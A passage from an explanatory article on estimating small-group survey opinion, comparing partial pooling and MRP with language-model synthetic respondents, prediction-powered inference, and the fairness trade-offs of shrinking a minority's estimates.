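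The reference strongly affects the overall level of a prediction. Imam also used the model to predict how passengers would respond to the closure of part of a metro line. With a standard estimate from transport research as the reference, the model predicted that 12% of affected riders would change their behaviour. Without a reference, it predicted 45%. The closure has not happened, so neither figure can be checked.

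Imam proposes an evidence gate for surveys unlike those in the training data. For each group and question, this rule compares a simple signal from the model's output with a threshold, which determines whether to use the model's adjustment or the reference. The signal's meaning varies between surveys, and a high signal can favour the adjustment in one and the reference in another. The researcher therefore sets the threshold for each survey using questions whose results are known.

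In Imam's test, half of each survey's questions set the threshold and the other half measured the error. On opinion surveys, the gate used the adjustment in 74% of cases, and the error was 6.8 points, compared with 7.8 for the reference. On a transit operator's survey, the adjustments raised the error from 5.1 points to 6.2, but the gate used them in only 2% of cases and kept the error at 5.1.

The gate in effect sets the multiplier to either zero or one. This is cruder than estimating the multiplier, but it helps avoid applying the model's adjustments in a survey where they are worthless. The gate can't help with a survey that has no earlier results. The evidence for it is thin, because Imam tested it with a model older than both versions in the main results, on data assembled before the final test procedure. Imam, who founded the company that sells the system, has not released the model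 or the training data, so other researchers can't reproduce the results.

### A tournament of ten estimators

Beating the national figure is a low standard for a method meant to supplement a survey, since a survey statistician would normally use partial pooling. In *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, Kim (2026) compared such a method directly with partial pooling, after registering the estimators, the error measures and the rule for declaring a winner.

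The data came from the Korea Media Panel Survey, an annual survey of media use. Kim divided 8,675 respondents from 2024 into fourteen groups by sex and seven age bands, and treated each group's result in the full survey as its true value. The main comparison used six yes-or-no questions, including whether people used YouTube, messaging apps and paid content subscriptions. Kim then drew 200 samples at each of five sizes (50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 people) and tested how well each method recovered the fourteen true values. A sample of 100 averages only about seven people per group.

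Three of the ten estimators used only simple averages from the sample: the direct estimate for each group, a version reweighted to match the population's sex, age and education, and the average of all respondents. Another was a regression on age and sex. Two used partial pooling. One was the multilevel model from MRP, with an effect for sex and a pooled effect for each age band. The other was a beta-binomial model that ignores age and sex and shrinks every group toward a common average. Two more used the previous year's survey, either copying its results or updating them with the new sample.

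The last two estimators used synthetic respondents. Gemini, from Google, and EXAONE, from the Korean company LG, had each answered the questions as about 8,000 invented people with detailed biographies. One estimator used the synthetic result for each group as a prior and updated it with the sample. The other estimated the synthetic panel's error as a linear function of age and subtracted it. Kim ran both separately for each language model.

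The table shows the average error in percentage points when the sample included all fourteen groups. The synthetic results are for EXAONE.

| Estimator | 50 respondents | 100 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 13.0 | 10.9 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Average of all respondents | 13.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 11.3 |
| MRP | 8.8 | 6.5 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Beta-binomial | 10.2 | 7.5 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Synthetic panel as a prior | 10.3 | 7.8 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
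| Synthetic panel with error subtracted | 8.7 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Previous year's results | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Kim fitted a curve to the direct estimate's errors and estimated that it would need about 384 respondents to be as accurate as MRP with 100. Kim had predicted that the direct estimate would match MRP at between 200 and 400 respondents, but MRP was still 1.7 points better with 800. The result for 100 respondents is not wholly independent evidence, because Kim had already seen it in a pilot study. The results for the other sample sizes are similar, with the direct estimate needing 3.4 to 4.1 times as many respondents as MRP.

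The synthetic panel with its estimated error subtracted was as accurate as MRP with 50 respondents, but less accurate with larger samples. A straight line in age can't fully describe the panel's error, and a larger sample only makes the estimate of that line more precise. With 800 respondents, the corrected panel was less accurate than averaging each group's own answers.

With new samples of up to 400 people, copying last year's results was more accurate on average than any method that didn't use them, but those results came from 9,699 people. In a comparison that wasn't part of the registered plan, Kim drew equally small samples from the previous year, and they did worse than MRP at every size. It still makes sense for a researcher who has last year's full survey to use it, and to combine it with new data once there is enough. With 800 new respondents, the combination reduced the error from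 3.7 points to 2.5.

### Groups the survey missed

Synthetic respondents seem most useful for a group that no survey has reached. Kim tested this by removing each of the fourteen groups from the sample in turn and estimating it from the other thirteen. The last two rows of the table show estimators that Kim added after the tournament.

| Estimator | 50 respondents | 200 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all respondents | 13.7 | 12.5 | 12.1 |
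| Beta-binomial | 14.2 | 12.9 | 12.6 |
| Synthetic panel as a prior (EXAONE) | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Synthetic panel with error subtracted (EXAONE) | 9.5 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| MRP | 11.1 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| MRP with the EXAONE panel as a predictor | 10.3 | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| MRP with the Gemini panel as a predictor | 8.3 | 5.4 | 3.7 |

The synthetic prior's error stayed at about 14.4 points however many people were in the sample, while MRP's fell from 11.09 to 4.59. The formula for the updated estimate explains why the prior can't learn. If the synthetic panel's figure for a group is p, and y of the group's n respondents say yes, the estimate is

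(y + κp)/(n + κ),

where κ is the number of respondents that the prior counts as. Suppose p is 55% and κ is 20. For a group with 25 respondents and 30% support, the estimate is about 41%. For a group with no respondents, y and n are both zero, so the estimate is exactly 55%, whatever κ is. Data from the other groups can change κ, and so the uncertainty around the 55%, but they have no way of changing the 55% itself. The same thing happened when Kim used last year's results as the prior. For a missing group, the estimate was always last year's figure.

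MRP can estimate values for a missing group because that group shares characteristics with others in the data. When women in their thirties are absent, the model estimates the effect of being in one's thirties from men of that age, and the effect of being a woman from women of other ages. This makes Kim's test fairly easy for MRP. Kim didn't try removing an entire age band, which would have left the model with much less relevant data.

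Subtracting the panel's estimated error worked better than using the panel as a prior, because the researcher can learn that error from the other groups. With 50 respondents, this estimator was on average 1.6 points more accurate than MRP, but it didn't lead in enough samples to win under the registered rule, which required a lead in nearly all of them. MRP was ahead on average from 200 respondents and clearly ahead from 400. Synthetic estimators won ten of their forty registered comparisons with the two partial-pooling models, all against the simpler beta-binomial model.

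Subtracting the estimated error adds noise, because the error is estimated from a sample. The correction was still worthwhile for the synthetic panel, which was far off to begin with. When Kim applied the same correction to last year's results, it raised their error from 3.7 points to 5.6 with 100 respondents and reduced it only slightly with 800.

One of the panel's failures came from mismatched ages, not from the language model. The survey's youngest band ran from 10 to 19, but the invented people were all at least 19, so the panel's "teenagers" were all 19. Their answers were much closer to those of real 19-year-olds than to those of the whole band. After Kim excluded the two teenage groups, the corrected panel clearly beat MRP with 50 respondents. But Kim chose this comparison after seeing the results, and the advantage was no longer clear against a slightly better version of MRP.

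The most promising result was also exploratory. Kim added the synthetic panel's figures to MRP as a predictor, alongside sex and age. The model includes a term γ(s_j − s̄), where s_j is the panel's figure for group j in log-odds and s̄ is the average over all groups. Subtracting the average removes the panel's overall bias, and the model estimates γ from the observed groups. Like the multiplier rτ/s, γ scales the panel's differences between groups, but it reflects what the panel adds beyond age and sex. If the panel's pattern across groups doesn't match the real one, γ stays near zero and the result is close to ordinary MRP.

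Adding the Gemini panel as a predictor reduced MRP's error for groups missing from the sample by 2.8 points with 50 respondents and by 0.9 points with 800. The EXAONE panel helped much less. When the sample included every group, the Gemini panel clearly helped only with 50 respondents, and the EXAONE panel had no clear benefit. The Gemini panel helped MRP more even though its estimates had been less accurate than the EXAONE panel's after each panel's estimated error was subtracted.

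Kim's results come from one country and concern media use, which changes strongly and fairly smoothly with age. Religious groups have no such order, so MRP might improve estimates less for them. MRP's 95% intervals were also too narrow. They contained the true value only 86% of the time with 50 respondents and 82% with 800, because a larger sample narrows the intervals without correcting errors from the model's simplifying assumptions.

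### Prediction-powered inference

Kim's corrections rely on a model of how the panel's error varies between groups. Prediction-powered inference avoids this by measuring the error directly on people who answered the survey. The researcher averages the model's predictions over a large file of people, such as census records, and then adds the average difference between the real and predicted answers among the respondents:

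estimate = average prediction in the large file + average of (answer − prediction) in the survey.

Suppose a model predicts 45% support on average for 10,000 records of people from the religious minority. For the 25 who took the poll, it predicts 47%, but their actual support is 30%. The correction is therefore −17 points, which lowers the 45% average to an estimate of 28%. If the model's predictions had all been 20 points lower, the correction would have been +3 points and the estimate would still have been 28%. Any constant error cancels out, so the method is valid even with a badly biased model, but the file and the survey must represent the same population.

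The benefit is lower variance than the survey alone would give. When the large file is big enough, nearly all the remaining noise comes from the correction, so the variance is about Var(answer − prediction)/n instead of Var(answer)/n. If the predictions are well scaled and explain a share R² of the variation in people's answers, the estimate is as precise as one from a survey of n/(1 − R²) respondents. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested this method on 83 opinion and health questions from two large US surveys, with the Census Bureau's American Community Survey as the large file. Predictions from statistical models trained on survey answers improved precision as much as adding 7% to 12% more respondents would. Predictions from language models helped less.

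Badly scaled predictions can make the estimate noisier. To avoid this, as with groups, the spread of the predictions has to be less than 2r times the spread of people's answers, where r is now the correlation across individuals. Synthetic respondents who give definite yes-or-no answers often vary about as much as real people, so their answers would need a correlation above 0.5. Researchers therefore use power tuning, which multiplies the predictions by a number λ chosen to minimise the variance of the estimate. The best λ is again r times the human spread divided by the model's. At λ = 0, the estimate is the ordinary survey average.

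In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) show how much the tuning matters. They had small language models answer three questions on behalf of US survey participants: how much they had eaten in a day, whether they lived better than their parents had, and how well Supreme Court justices kept politics out of their decisions. They compared four ways of generating the answers and used 100 human responses for the correction.

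| Method | Average error, as a share of the true value | Change in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 35% to 86% | – |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 7% to 19% | 32% to 43% smaller |
| Tuned correction | 3% to 5% | 1% to 7% larger |

The ranges cover the four ways of generating answers, averaged over the three questions. The tuned correction's best single result was a 14% larger effective sample, on the food question. The average values of λ were only 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 for the three questions, so the corrected estimates came almost entirely from the human answers. The low error therefore mostly reflects the human sample, since the average of 100 randomly chosen people is unbiased without a model, and the synthetic answers only made the estimates slightly more precise.

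In *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, Jiang and Liu (2026) asked a model the same question several times and trained a second, smaller model to predict the human answer from all the replies together. This method cut the prediction error by more than half on several tasks. Unlike prediction-powered inference, it doesn't guarantee that the resulting average is unbiased.

### Noisy corrections for small groups

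For the minority, prediction-powered inference hardly improves on the poll. If the model explains 10% of the variation in people's answers, the variance of the estimate falls from 100 to 90, and the standard error from 10 points to 9.5. The average of the model's 10,000 predictions has little sampling error, but the correction depends on the same 25 people as the poll.

An alternative is to measure the model's average error across all of the poll's respondents and correct every group's estimate by that amount. With 1,000 respondents, the correction would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, but it would be right for the minority only if the model made the same error for the minority as for everyone else. Suppose a model's estimate is 12 points too high for men and 2 points too low for women, which makes its overall estimate 5 points too high. Subtracting 5 from both estimates leaves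 the one for men 7 points too high and the one for women 7 points too low.

Krsteski and colleagues found this pattern when they applied one overall correction to the food question. The error fell for six of the seven subgroups they examined, including men (from 13.9% to 8.7%), but rose for women, from 4.6% to 7.3%.

*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) examines what else groups can share. It points out that using one correction for all groups gives biased results if the model's errors differ even slightly between them. Applying the shared correction before each group's own doesn't help, because the second step cancels the first. If the researcher lowers every prediction by 5 points, the group's own correction rises by 5. Rescaling the predictions also doesn't help when the sample is large enough,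 because power tuning would have set the right scale anyway.

They proved that data from other groups can improve on a tuned correction only by revealing a curve in the relationship between predictions and real answers. For example, a model might distinguish well between opponents and neutral people but give all supporters the same score, however strong their support. Their method learns such a curve from the other groups but still corrects each group with its own respondents' answers. In a test of 72 comparisons, each with 40 human-rated items, it produced narrower intervals than the standard method. The items were pairs of chatbot answers about an election, so the test gives little evidence of how curved the relationship is for survey predictions.

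The group's own correction is unbiased but noisy, and the common one is precise but biased, which is the original choice between no pooling and complete pooling. Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, respond with partial pooling. They first compute each group's estimate with a tuned correction. Then they shrink it toward the model's average prediction for that group, with a weight of

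ω/(ω + v_j)

on the corrected estimate, where v_j is that estimate's variance. The number ω takes the place of τ². It reflects how far the model's predictions typically are from the groups' true values, in squared points.

For the minority, the corrected estimate was 28%, with a variance of about 90, and the model's prediction was 45%. If ω is 100, the corrected estimate gets 53% of the weight and the result is 36%. If the model has been very accurate for other groups and ω is 25, the result is 41%. If it has been inaccurate and ω is 900, the result is between 29% and 30%.

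Nobody knows the true values, so Li and Ignatiadis can't measure the model's error directly. They derive a formula that estimates the total squared error for any ω from the data alone. The formula accounts for the model's predictions being used in both the corrected estimate and its target. They then choose the ω with the smallest estimated total. As the number of groups grows, the average squared error becomes no higher than that of the corrected estimates or the model's predictions, whichever is lower. When all groups have the same variance v and the model's average squared error is b, the limit is vb/(v + b), or about 47 if v is 90 and b is 100.

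This method shrinks toward the model's raw prediction, including any overall bias. If a model were 30 points too high for every group, its squared error would be at least 900, and the method would give it almost no weight, even if it had the differences between groups exactly right. A researcher could make better use of such a model by first replacing its overall level with the survey's and rescaling its deviations.

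Li and Ignatiadis tested the method on Amazon reviews, using earlier and much smaller language models to predict the ratings. The direct estimates had an average squared error of 24.3 thousandths. With the weaker of two models, the tuned correction reduced the error to 10.6, and shrinkage then reduced it to 8.5. With the stronger model, the correction reduced it to 6.3, and shrinkage nearly halved that to 3.3. The final estimates were closer to the truth than the direct ones for 71% of groups with the weaker model and 81% with the stronger one.

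For the other groups, the direct estimate was closer. Shrinkage also makes uncertainty harder to report. Without shrinkage, each group's correction has a standard error, and its interval is reliable if the group has enough respondents. Emmenegger and colleagues note that shrinking the estimates can leave a single group without a valid interval, even when it lowers the total error. In their simulations, power tuning on very small samples also made the intervals too narrow, because the same few people were used both to set λ and to estimate the remaining error. They avoided this by fixing λ at one, which in theory gives up some precision, but the loss was small once they had learned a good curve from the other groups.

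## Whose error should count when minority views are represented

Statisticians usually judge shrinkage by the total error across groups, but a low total can include a large error for one small group. For example, ten groups of 25 respondents might average 55% support for a policy, with σ and τ both at 10 points. True support is 60% in seven groups, 50% in two, and 30% in the small religious minority. The minority is therefore 25 points from the average, compared with 5 points for each of the other groups.

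Partial pooling cuts the mean squared error for each of the nine from 100 to about 31, but raises the minority's from 100 to 181. The average across the ten groups falls from 100 to about 46. Whether pooling is an improvement depends on how one combines the groups' errors.

### Four ways to add up the errors

The average of 46 counts every group equally. A newspaper might prefer to count every person equally, so that its figures are accurate for as many people as possible. If the minority makes up 1% of the population and the other nine groups share the rest evenly, the average error per person is 100 with no pooling, 33 with the usual partial pooling and 31 with complete pooling. Complete pooling is slightly better than partial pooling here, even though it reports 55% for every group, which is 25 points too high for the minority. Heavier partial pooling, with about 24% of the weight on each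 group's own data, lowers the average error per person to 24 but leaves the minority with an error of about 367.

Someone who cares most about the worst-served group would reject complete pooling, which gives the minority an error of 625, and would prefer no pooling to the usual partial pooling. Lighter pooling would be better still. If the pollster puts 86% of the weight on each group's own data instead of 50%, the minority's error is 86 and the error for each of the other groups is 75. Choosing this weight requires knowing that no group lies much more than 25 points from the average. If a group could lie any distance from the average, no method could guarantee a largest error below 100, the error of the direct estimate.

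Efron and Morris proposed a compromise that limits how far pooling can move an estimate. With a limit of one standard error, the minority's error falls from 181 to 155, while the average error across groups rises only from 46 to 47.

Many readers only want to know whether most of a group supports the policy, so the mistake that matters to them is an estimate on the wrong side of 50%. Eight of the ten groups have a majority, and the other two are evenly divided. With no pooling, each group at 60% has a 16% chance of appearing on the wrong side, and the minority has a 2% chance. With partial pooling, the chance is 7% for each of the eight. This lowers the expected number of mistakes from 1.1 to 0.5 but triples the minority's risk. Complete pooling always puts the minority on the wrong side and makes no other mistakes.

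| Method | Average error per group | Average error per person | Largest error for any group | Expected mistakes about majorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.1 |
| 86% weight on own data | 76 | 75 | 86 | 1.0 |
| Partial pooling (50% weight) | 46 | 33 | 181 | 0.5 |
| Partial pooling, at most 10 points | 47 | 36 | 155 | 0.5 |
| Complete pooling | 85 | 31 | 625 | 1.0 |

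Partial pooling can improve a group's estimate by one measure and worsen it by another. For a group with 40% support, it would lower the mean squared error from 100 to 81, but the chance of wrongly estimating the group's support at above 50% would rise from 16% to 31%.

Researchers who score language models on many groups face the same choice. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) compares averages that weight every observation equally, averages that weight every group equally, and scores for the worst-scoring group. It concludes that none is right for every purpose and that researchers should choose according to what they claim. A pollster who claims to describe the minority should therefore report the likely error for the minority.

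One can also choose a measure between the average and the worst case. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of formulas for combining people's welfare, ranging from the utilitarian average to a rule, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, that counts only the worst-off person. Errors can be combined in a similar way by raising each group's mean squared error to a power p, averaging the results and taking the p-th root. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and as p grows, the largest error dominates. In the ten-group example, partial pooling beats no pooling until p reaches about 3.9, so it looks worse only to someone who cares much more about large errors than about small ones.

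### Two kinds of erasure

An estimate can hide how a group's average differs from the population's, or it can hide disagreement within the group, and fixing one error can make the other worse.

Shrinkage always removes part of a group's distinctiveness, but its effect on dissenters depends on where the average lies. The 30% of the minority who support the policy disagree with most of their group, and moving the estimate to 42.5% makes them look more numerous than they are. If 95% of the country and 70% of the minority supported some other policy, moving the estimate halfway to the national average would give 82.5%, reducing the apparent dissent within the minority from 30% to 17.5%. If a language model always gave the group's most common answer, the group would look very distinctive, but nobody in it would appear to support the first policy.

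Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, found this second kind of erasure in OpenAI's text-davinci-003, an early chat-style model. They compared nine models with 60 US demographic groups on 1,498 questions from Pew surveys. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of the probability on one answer. It gave President Biden an approval rating above 99%, and its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates. Someone who checked only the most common answers would have thought it represented Democrats well. Most of the models matched a group better when told to imitate it, but they still represented some groups much better than others.

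Later work has weakened one part of that study, its ranking of groups by how closely the models matched them. Santurkar and colleagues had reported poor matches for people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models scored best on such comparisons for groups whose answers were evenly balanced, so the ranking may be weak evidence of whose opinions the models had learned. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) used the same questions to test reward models, which score replies during preference training, and found that the groups ranked in a similar order for every model. That could reflect a shared bias or the same problem with the comparison. The finding about text-davinci-003's near-certain answers doesn't depend on these rankings.

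Newer models can estimate opinion more accurately if asked for percentages. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.6's stated distributions were on average 14 points from the real ones, compared with 27 points for an equal split between the options. But low average error doesn't ensure that a model makes the right groups distinctive. *Population Fidelity* (Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four World Values Survey questions, sorting people into more than 600 narrow groups by country, age, education and other traits. The median accuracy score was 0.83 out of 1, but the median score for whether the right groups differed was only 0.06. Sampling error in narrow groups would lower the second score even for a perfect model, though probably not by that much.

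Da Silva and colleagues also trained models on Mexican survey answers. This brought the models' overall average closer to Mexico's but did not make the models better at representing the differences among Mexicans.

Other studies have tested whether models understate the variety within groups. For *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 52,000 short stories, biographies and similar texts about Americans of different races and genders. Texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans resembled each other more than texts about White Americans did, by 0.18 to 0.33 standard deviations. The difference between women and men was about 0.04. This is evidence that the model portrays some groups too narrowly, but not that it misestimates their opinions, because the texts weren't survey answers.

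A model can leave out minority views even when it has the dissenters' actual words. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected comments from 300 people on each of ten public questions and had 18 models summarise them. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. A model trained for the task scored the summaries, but its ratings correlated at only about 0.48 with people's own, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

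### Three standards for a pluralistic model

Whether shrinkage is appropriate also depends on how a model should handle disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues define three standards. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. A steerably pluralistic model adopts a perspective that the user requests. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

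Under the Overton standard, a view needs to appear, whatever its exact share of support. Shrinkage does harm only if it changes which views qualify. For example, a developer might include any view that at least 10% of some group holds. If 16% of the minority hold a view that only 2% of the country shares, shrinking the minority's estimate halfway toward the national figure gives 9%, and the view is excluded. Without shrinkage, though, sampling error could push views that hardly anyone holds over the threshold.

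In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how many views models cover. They asked 1,208 Americans for their opinions on 60 questions and had them rate how well replies from eight models represented those opinions. On average, the models covered 39% of views when every view counted equally, and 48% when each view was weighted by the number of people who held it. On gun control, for example, a reply that included only two of the six views, one held by 61% of participants and the other by 5%, would still cover about two-thirds of the participants.

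A model can sound balanced and still leave out views. Among the seven models that Poole-Dayan and colleagues could compare, those that people had judged more politically neutral tended to cover fewer views, perhaps because a bland centrist answer omits minority positions, but seven models are too few to establish a pattern. Less variety between replies can be harmless under this standard. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that much of the variety that seems to disappear in post-training reappears inside longer replies, which combine views that the original model would have given separately.

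If a reply presents every view the same way, readers may think that a fringe position has as much support as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has. To do this, the developer needs estimates for each group and has to decide how much to pool them.

Under the steerable standard, a user who asks for the minority's view wants that group's opinion, so moving the answer toward the national average makes it less faithful if the group really differs. But moving it far from the average isn't necessarily faithful. Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring how much closer the request brings the model to the group's real answers. If a model's usual answer is 55% and the minority's true support is 30%, an answer of 42.5% halves the error. An answer of 5% moves four times as far but leaves the error unchanged at 25 points. They also recommend testing questions on which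 the groups agree, since a model that responds only to the group's name may produce a difference where none exists.

Under the distributional standard, the effect of shrinkage depends on which population is chosen. If it is the whole country, shrinkage hardly matters, because higher estimates for some groups offset lower ones for others. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups in which 80% and 20% prefer an option. A model that swaps the two figures still gets the national 50% right. If the population is the minority itself, shrinkage increases the expected error, because this minority is so far from the average. Matching a national distribution also gives rare views little exposure. A view held by 1% of people appears in about one reply in a hundred, so most users never see it.

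A developer may deliberately give neglected views more space than their share of the population. Wu and Bodhwani consider this defensible in a tool for public deliberation if the developer makes clear that the tool doesn't estimate public opinion.

### The case against pooling a small group

People who answer a survey can reasonably expect the figure for their group to show what they said. The minority's pooled estimate of 42.5% gives half its weight to an average of other groups, so members of the minority might well object that outsiders' answers have diluted their own.

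In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson make a related argument against replacing people with language models. They point to a long history of outsiders speaking for marginalised groups. For instance, many people with autism want accommodation and less stigma, but caretakers and relatives who spoke for them pushed for medical treatment. This objection would remain even if models became accurate, because it is about who gets to speak.

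They also object to uniform portrayals. Their study recruited 3,200 people, and the models' answers varied less than the human ones on nearly every measure. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered 100 times as members of one identity group, they tended to use only three of the five answer categories. When the models described life as a non-binary person, they often focused on people ignoring their pronouns, as if all non-binary people used the same ones. Raising the temperature did not make the answers as varied as the human ones, even at settings where GPT-4 began to write nonsense.

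Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson consider replacing people with such models most harmful when a question asks what it is like to belong to a group, and less harmful for tasks such as labelling offensive messages. They accept that researchers may want models to supplement people in pilot studies, or when taking part would expose people to distressing material.

Only part of this argument applies to statistical shrinkage. A hierarchical model uses real people's answers, including the minority's own, whereas a language model may have no answers from the group. A pollster who shrinks a group's average can also still report how much its members' answers varied.

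A stronger objection to pooling is that it moves an unusual group's estimates toward the majority in every poll. Averaging repeated polls reduces sampling error but doesn't remove this bias. Over ten polls with 25 minority members each, the average of the minority's direct estimates would typically be about 3 points from the true value, while the average of its pooled estimates would be nearly 13 points off. A pollster can avoid most of the added error by combining the ten polls before pooling. The minority's own data then get 91% of the weight, and the typical error is under 4 points.

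### False extremes without pooling

Leaving estimates unpooled can also misrepresent small groups by attributing to them extreme views that their members don't hold. If eighty groups of 25 respondents all had true support of 55%, about four direct estimates would be at least 20 points off. Pooled estimates with a pooling weight of one half would almost never be that far off.

A false report that a religious minority rejects a popular policy could increase prejudice against its members. Wu and Bodhwani similarly warn that a model amplifies stereotypes when it predicts differences on questions where groups agree. They support partial pooling for groups with few respondents, as long as the researcher states the assumptions behind it.

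The duty to report what people said doesn't settle the matter either. A pollster can fulfil it by publishing the answers of the 25 members who took part. Saying that 30% of the whole minority supports the policy is a claim about thousands of people whom nobody interviewed. They have as much interest in an accurate figure as the 25 have in seeing their answers counted.

This defence of pooling is much weaker when earlier surveys show the group is unusual, because pooling then replaces a random error with a predictable one toward the overall average.

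### Withholding an estimate, showing uncertainty or interviewing more people

A pollster could publish nothing about a group with so few respondents. This avoids publishing a wrong figure, but readers may then assume that the group resembles the country as a whole. That assumption amounts to complete pooling, which has the largest error for the minority of any method in the table.

Another option is to publish each subgroup's estimate with its uncertainty and number of respondents, as Wu and Bodhwani recommend. The minority's 95% range is about 10% to 50% for the direct estimate and about 29% to 56% for the pooled one.

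The narrower range produced by pooling is less trustworthy for an unusual group. In the ten-group example, it would include the true value about 99% of the time for the nine groups near the average, but only about 61% of the time for the minority. The direct estimate's range would include the true value about 95% of the time for every group. Publishing both ranges would show readers how much the result depends on pooling.

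Of these options, only interviewing more people provides new information about the group. With 75 more interviews in the minority, its own data would get 80% of the weight, its mean squared error would fall from 181 to 41, and the average error across the ten groups would fall from 46 to 32. If the pollster spread those interviews evenly over all ten groups, the minority's error would still be about 143 and the average about 41. Concentrating them on the minority is therefore better on both measures, but the pollster needs some reason to suspect beforehand that this group is the unusual one.

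Surveying more members of a small minority is expensive. If the minority makes up 1% of the population, a random sample would need about 7,500 more respondents to include another 75 of its members, unless the pollster has another way to find them.

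## How survey statisticians check for excessive shrinkage

A single poll usually can't show whether a model has shrunk its estimates too far. If partial pooling puts the small religious minority at 42.5% when the true value is 30%, the poll can't reliably reveal the error, because the raw figure from the group's 25 respondents could easily be 10 points off. Statisticians therefore test their methods on cases where they know the true values or have much better data. Researchers can use the same tests to find out whether a language model makes groups look too similar.

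### Finding true values

Census counts and election results are exact, but censuses rarely ask about opinions. Election forecasts can also fail for reasons other than shrinkage, as some did in Britain in 2024 because their samples had the wrong mix of voters.

Statisticians can also treat the results of a large survey as the truth and check their estimates against them. *Measuring uncertainty associated with model-based small area estimators* (Rao, Rubin-Bleuer and Estevao, 2018) describes a Canadian example. Two researchers compared pooled and direct estimates of local unemployment rates, both from the Labour Force Survey, with rates from the much larger National Household Survey. The pooled estimates had much smaller errors than the direct ones.

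Researchers can also treat a large survey as the whole population, draw many small samples from it and see how well a method recovers the full survey's results. Any bias in who answers the large survey is also present in the small samples, so the errors come only from sampling and the method. For the same reason, this test can't show whether the people who answer surveys resemble those who don't.

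Buttice and Highton (2013), in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, tested MRP this way on 89 policy questions, each answered by at least 25,000 Americans. For each question, they drew 200 samples of 1,500 people and estimated opinion in every state. About half the states would have fewer than 20 respondents in such a sample.

The average correlation between the estimates and the true state values ranged from 0.09 for the worst question to 0.91 for the best, with a median of 0.56. Buttice and Highton also divided the average error by the standard deviation of the true values. If state opinion follows a normal distribution, giving every state the true average would score about 0.8 on this measure. MRP scored above 0.75 on nearly half of the questions, so on those it was at best slightly better than complete pooling. Direct estimates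 tended to do even worse on the questions where MRP did badly, so these results aren't a reason to abandon pooling.

MRP did well when states differed a lot and when its state-level predictors (past presidential vote and the share of religious conservatives) closely tracked opinion. In simulations, the average correlation was 0.17 when both conditions were weak and 0.87 when both were strong. On abortion, gay rights and stem cell research, the correlation averaged 0.81, compared with 0.51 on the other questions. But Buttice and Highton found that a single sample of 1,500 people can't reliably show whether either condition holds, so a pollster needs reasons from outside the survey to believe that the predictors suit the question.

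### The slope test

If the true values are known, a statistician can plot each group's true value against its estimate and fit a straight line. A slope of 1 means groups with estimates 10 points apart really differ by 10 points on average. If the slope is above 1, the real differences are larger than the estimated ones, so the estimates have too little spread. If it is below 1, the estimated differences are too large.

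For simple partial pooling, the slope shows exactly how far the weight is from its best value. Suppose a model puts a weight of v on each group's own data, when the best weight is w. The slope is the covariance of the true values and the estimates, vτ², divided by the variance of the estimates, v²(τ² + σ²). This simplifies to

slope = w/v.

Reversing the regression, so that the true value predicts the estimate, gives a slope of v. The table shows both slopes for groups of 25 respondents when σ and τ are both 10 points, which makes the best weight 50%.

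| Weight on the group's own data | Slope of truth on estimate | Slope of estimate on truth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no pooling) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 50% (best) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 25% | 2 | 0.25 |

The weight that makes the estimates most accurate overall moves every group's estimate halfway to the average, so regressing the estimates on the true values gives a slope of only 0.5. But groups with a pooled estimate of 42.5% have true values that average 42.5%, so regressing the true values on the estimates gives a slope of 1.

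To find out whether a forecasting model shrank too much, an analyst should sort constituencies by the forecast rather than by the actual result. If the analyst sorts them by the result, even good pooled estimates will be too high where a party did badly and too low where it did well.

The test also works for language models. If a model's deviations have a spread of s, the real deviations have a spread of τ, and the correlation between them is r, the slope of truth on estimate is rτ/s. This slope is also the multiplier that best corrects the model's deviations, so a slope of 1 means only that rescaling them wouldn't help. The model can still be inaccurate, because small deviations that correlate weakly with the real ones can produce the same slope as large deviations that correlate strongly.

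A single line can also hide problems in parts of the data, such as small groups being shrunk too much and large ones too little, so it helps to fit separate lines by group size. In the earlier example with 45 groups at 58% and five at 28%, the usual pooling weight gives an expected slope of 1, even though pooling more than doubles the mean squared error for each of the five.

Statisticians can use direct estimates from a separate sample in place of the true values, because the random errors in those estimates don't change the expected slope. Estimates from the same sample are unsuitable because their errors also affect the pooled estimates. Using them under simple partial pooling would give an expected slope of 1/v, or 2 with the best weight in the table.

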